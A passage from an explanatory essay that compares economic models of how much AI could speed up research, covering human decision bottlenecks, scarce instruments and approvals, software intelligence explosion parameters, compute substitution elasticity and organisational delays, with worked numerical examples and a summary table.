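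The estimate could also be too low. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulations or better reasoning would replace experiments, because it is hard to predict. If AI halved the number of times the project had to go through its slow biological steps, the three months spent on them would become one and a half, and the best case would rise from 10 to about 17 times as fast.

### Decisions that need a person

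The limits so far would apply to a research project with no people in it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers the work people have to do when they use AI. In Liang's model, a task is a long series of decisions. The AI can infer what the person wants for most of them, but a share ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, and for those the person has to say. The person must also divide up the task, check the results and correct mistakes. For a task with E decisions,

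human effort = (ν + cost of checking + cost of correcting + cost of dividing up) × E

The share ν plays the same role as 1 − f in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the decisions need a person and take as long as before, the whole task can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still needs twice as much human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of decisions are novel and a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a decision. A much better AI system, which makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself, reduces this to 0.36. The person spends 0.3 of that specifying what they want.

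Liang thinks the model is consistent with Amodei's forecast. AI would speed up the routine parts of biology enormously, but insights have to come one after another, which would explain why a century of progress takes years rather than months. Liang also says the model could fail if an AI system learned during a task. If the chance of needing help fell to a half at the second decision, a third at the third and so on, a person would have to specify only about 7 of 1,000 decisions, compared with 300 if the share stayed at 30 percent.

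A more basic problem is that "novel" in Liang's model means that the AI can't tell what a person wants, while in science it usually means that nobody knows the answer. Nobody knows how to prove a famous conjecture, but a mathematician can ask for a proof in one sentence. OpenAI's model produced most of its October proofs from a single prompt, so people specified almost nothing, even when the proofs had many steps. Liang's conclusion that AI won't speed up work at the frontier therefore doesn't hold for problems that people can state precisely. It is more plausible for research in which people discover what they are looking for as they go.

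### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would hold science back if AI did nearly all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. He calls the change a *scarcity inversion*. Ideas, software and analysis would become plentiful, and four other things would become scarce:

- selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention
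- physical access to instruments, materials and observations
- validation, or establishing which conclusions the evidence supports
- institutional authority to act on the results and answer for the consequences

In one of his examples, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment. Simulations reduce the list to 40, the programme pays to make six, and there is enough instrument time to test two. The laboratory would still test two if the agents proposed a million.

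One objection is that AI should also help with selection and validation, since both are largely reasoning. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI could find suitable patients for trials sooner by reading health records. DeBardeleben accepts that AI would make selection and validation easier, but argues that some tasks need something reasoning can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can give a decision public legitimacy. He also thinks a person or institution has to answer for certain decisions, because nobody can hold today's AI agents responsible in the same way.

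This is a good answer for physical access and authority, but selection and validation would stay scarce only where they depend on new measurements or somebody's approval. Better selection could also make up for a lot of missing instrument time, especially in fields where most experiments now fail.

AI could still select experiments badly. DeBardeleben warns that proposals can all look good while sharing one mistaken assumption, and suggests that laboratories reserve some time for experiments that might overturn it. He also argues that national laboratories like his own would become more valuable. His employer would benefit from that conclusion, but it does follow from his argument. He makes an exception for mathematics and other fields that need only computers, because they don't depend on this scarce equipment.

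### AI research as a special case

Experiments in AI research are computations, so researchers don't have to wait for cells or trees to grow. The AI systems they produce can also do further AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all of this research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software would let the same hardware run more of these systems, which would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

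In a simple example of how these two effects compete, one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the hardware can run two systems. Each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before in the first version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the second.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if it grows by half | Months |
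|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows down in the first version and speeds up in the second. If the second pattern continued, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit before then.

Forethought defines r as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In terms of the idea production function, r is λ/β. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the whole economy, so whether progress in AI software accelerates depends heavily on which of the two it resembles.

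The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought puts r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, after allowing for other kinds of improvement. Progress could be fast for a while even if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about 30-fold in ten months.

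### Are there enough computers for the experiments?

The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Past progress in software came while computing power was growing quickly, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if hardware stayed fixed. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Because of the objection, Forethought still lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

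Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs are like pilots and planes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. If C is computing power, L is the amount of thinking and both have equal weight, then

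research effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Suppose AI provides 100 times as much thinking while computing power for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | About 35 times |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with a share of 50 percent. Amdahl's law is therefore a special case of the formula, and forecasts that use it assume that thinking is a fairly poor substitute for experiments.

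Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got two answers with opposite implications. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion of progress if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. But leading models also grew, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero.

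The data are too weak to decide between the two results. They include only 27 yearly observations, and because the companies seldom publish such figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Still, the results show that the disagreement depends on whether small experiments predict how large models will behave. The TasteVal result, in which an AI model needed less than half the computing power that the best human experts did, suggests that thinking can replace some experiments, but it doesn't show what happens when the only useful experiment is a very large one.

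*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and the computing power needed to train and run the models as possible limits, alongside computing power for experiments. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) argues that AI research depends on intuition about messy data and on risky bets that AI systems would not be trained to make. It rejects the forecast that research could soon go 100 times as fast, made in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

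A reader's reply to that essay explains the scenario's numbers. AI that matched the best engineers only at coding would make research about 5 times faster. AI that matched the best researchers at everything would make it about 25 times faster, using 200,000 copies that each work at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of 8 million researchers. Even this very optimistic forecast therefore assumes that most of the extra thinking would be wasted.

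### The pace of organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between these forecasts and the view that AI will change little. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They criticise AI executives who predict a compressed century for often ignoring such limits. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists constraints from laws, habits and governments, though he expects AI to find ways round many of them.

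Kapoor and colleagues also think people give up too easily after identifying a bottleneck. For example, they want to know whether simulations or different rules could make clinical trials faster, while people who point out that trials take years usually treat that as the end of the argument. They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. But in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on problems with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

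The position includes no figure, but adding the wait for funding, which the 36-month biomedical project left out, shows how much organisations matter. Blekhman writes that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months. With a 15-month wait, the project takes 51 months. The best AI and robots would cut the research to 3.6 months but would not shorten the wait, so the total would be 18.6 months and the speed-up would fall from 10 times to 2.7 times. If funders also decided within four weeks, the total would be about four and a half months, or 11 times as fast as now.

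Blekhman describes a company that changed its organisation to match its AI. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept vets on standby. This is good evidence that people can remove some delays within a single company. A government would find it harder to do the same for a whole country's trials.

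Kapoor and colleagues are mostly concerned with how fast AI changes society rather than how fast people make discoveries. A new drug, for example, changes medicine only when patients take it, so someone could accept a tenfold speed-up in biology and still expect hospitals to change slowly.

### What each explanation implies

The table below gives a figure for each explanation. Some figures come from imaginary projects and others from guesses, so the differences between rows are more informative than the exact values. The figure for mathematics is probably too low, because it assumes a tenth of the work would stay at human speed, but in 2026 AI often produced and checked whole proofs.

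| Explanation | What AI would change | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive limits | Thinking takes almost no time, but the experiments stay the same | 1.25 for the foresters, 3 to 4 for biomedical projects, 10 or more for mathematics |
| Environmental fit, hopeful reading | AI also chooses better experiments, so researchers need fewer | 5 for the foresters, about 10 for biology if Amodei is right |
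| Environmental fit, discouraging reading | AI does well only where somebody can check the answers quickly | 10 or more for mathematics, little for open-ended research |
| Search cost | Ten times as many researchers work on harder and harder ideas | Up to 10 at first, then back towards 1 unless their number keeps growing faster; in AI research, continued acceleration if r stays above 1 |
| External bottlenecks, if AI only thinks | Reading, planning and analysis speed up, but waiting and approvals don't | 1.05 in Blekhman's example, at most 1.4 for aviation |
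| External bottlenecks, if people also remove them | Robots do the laboratory work, and funders and journals decide quickly | About 10 for a biomedical project |
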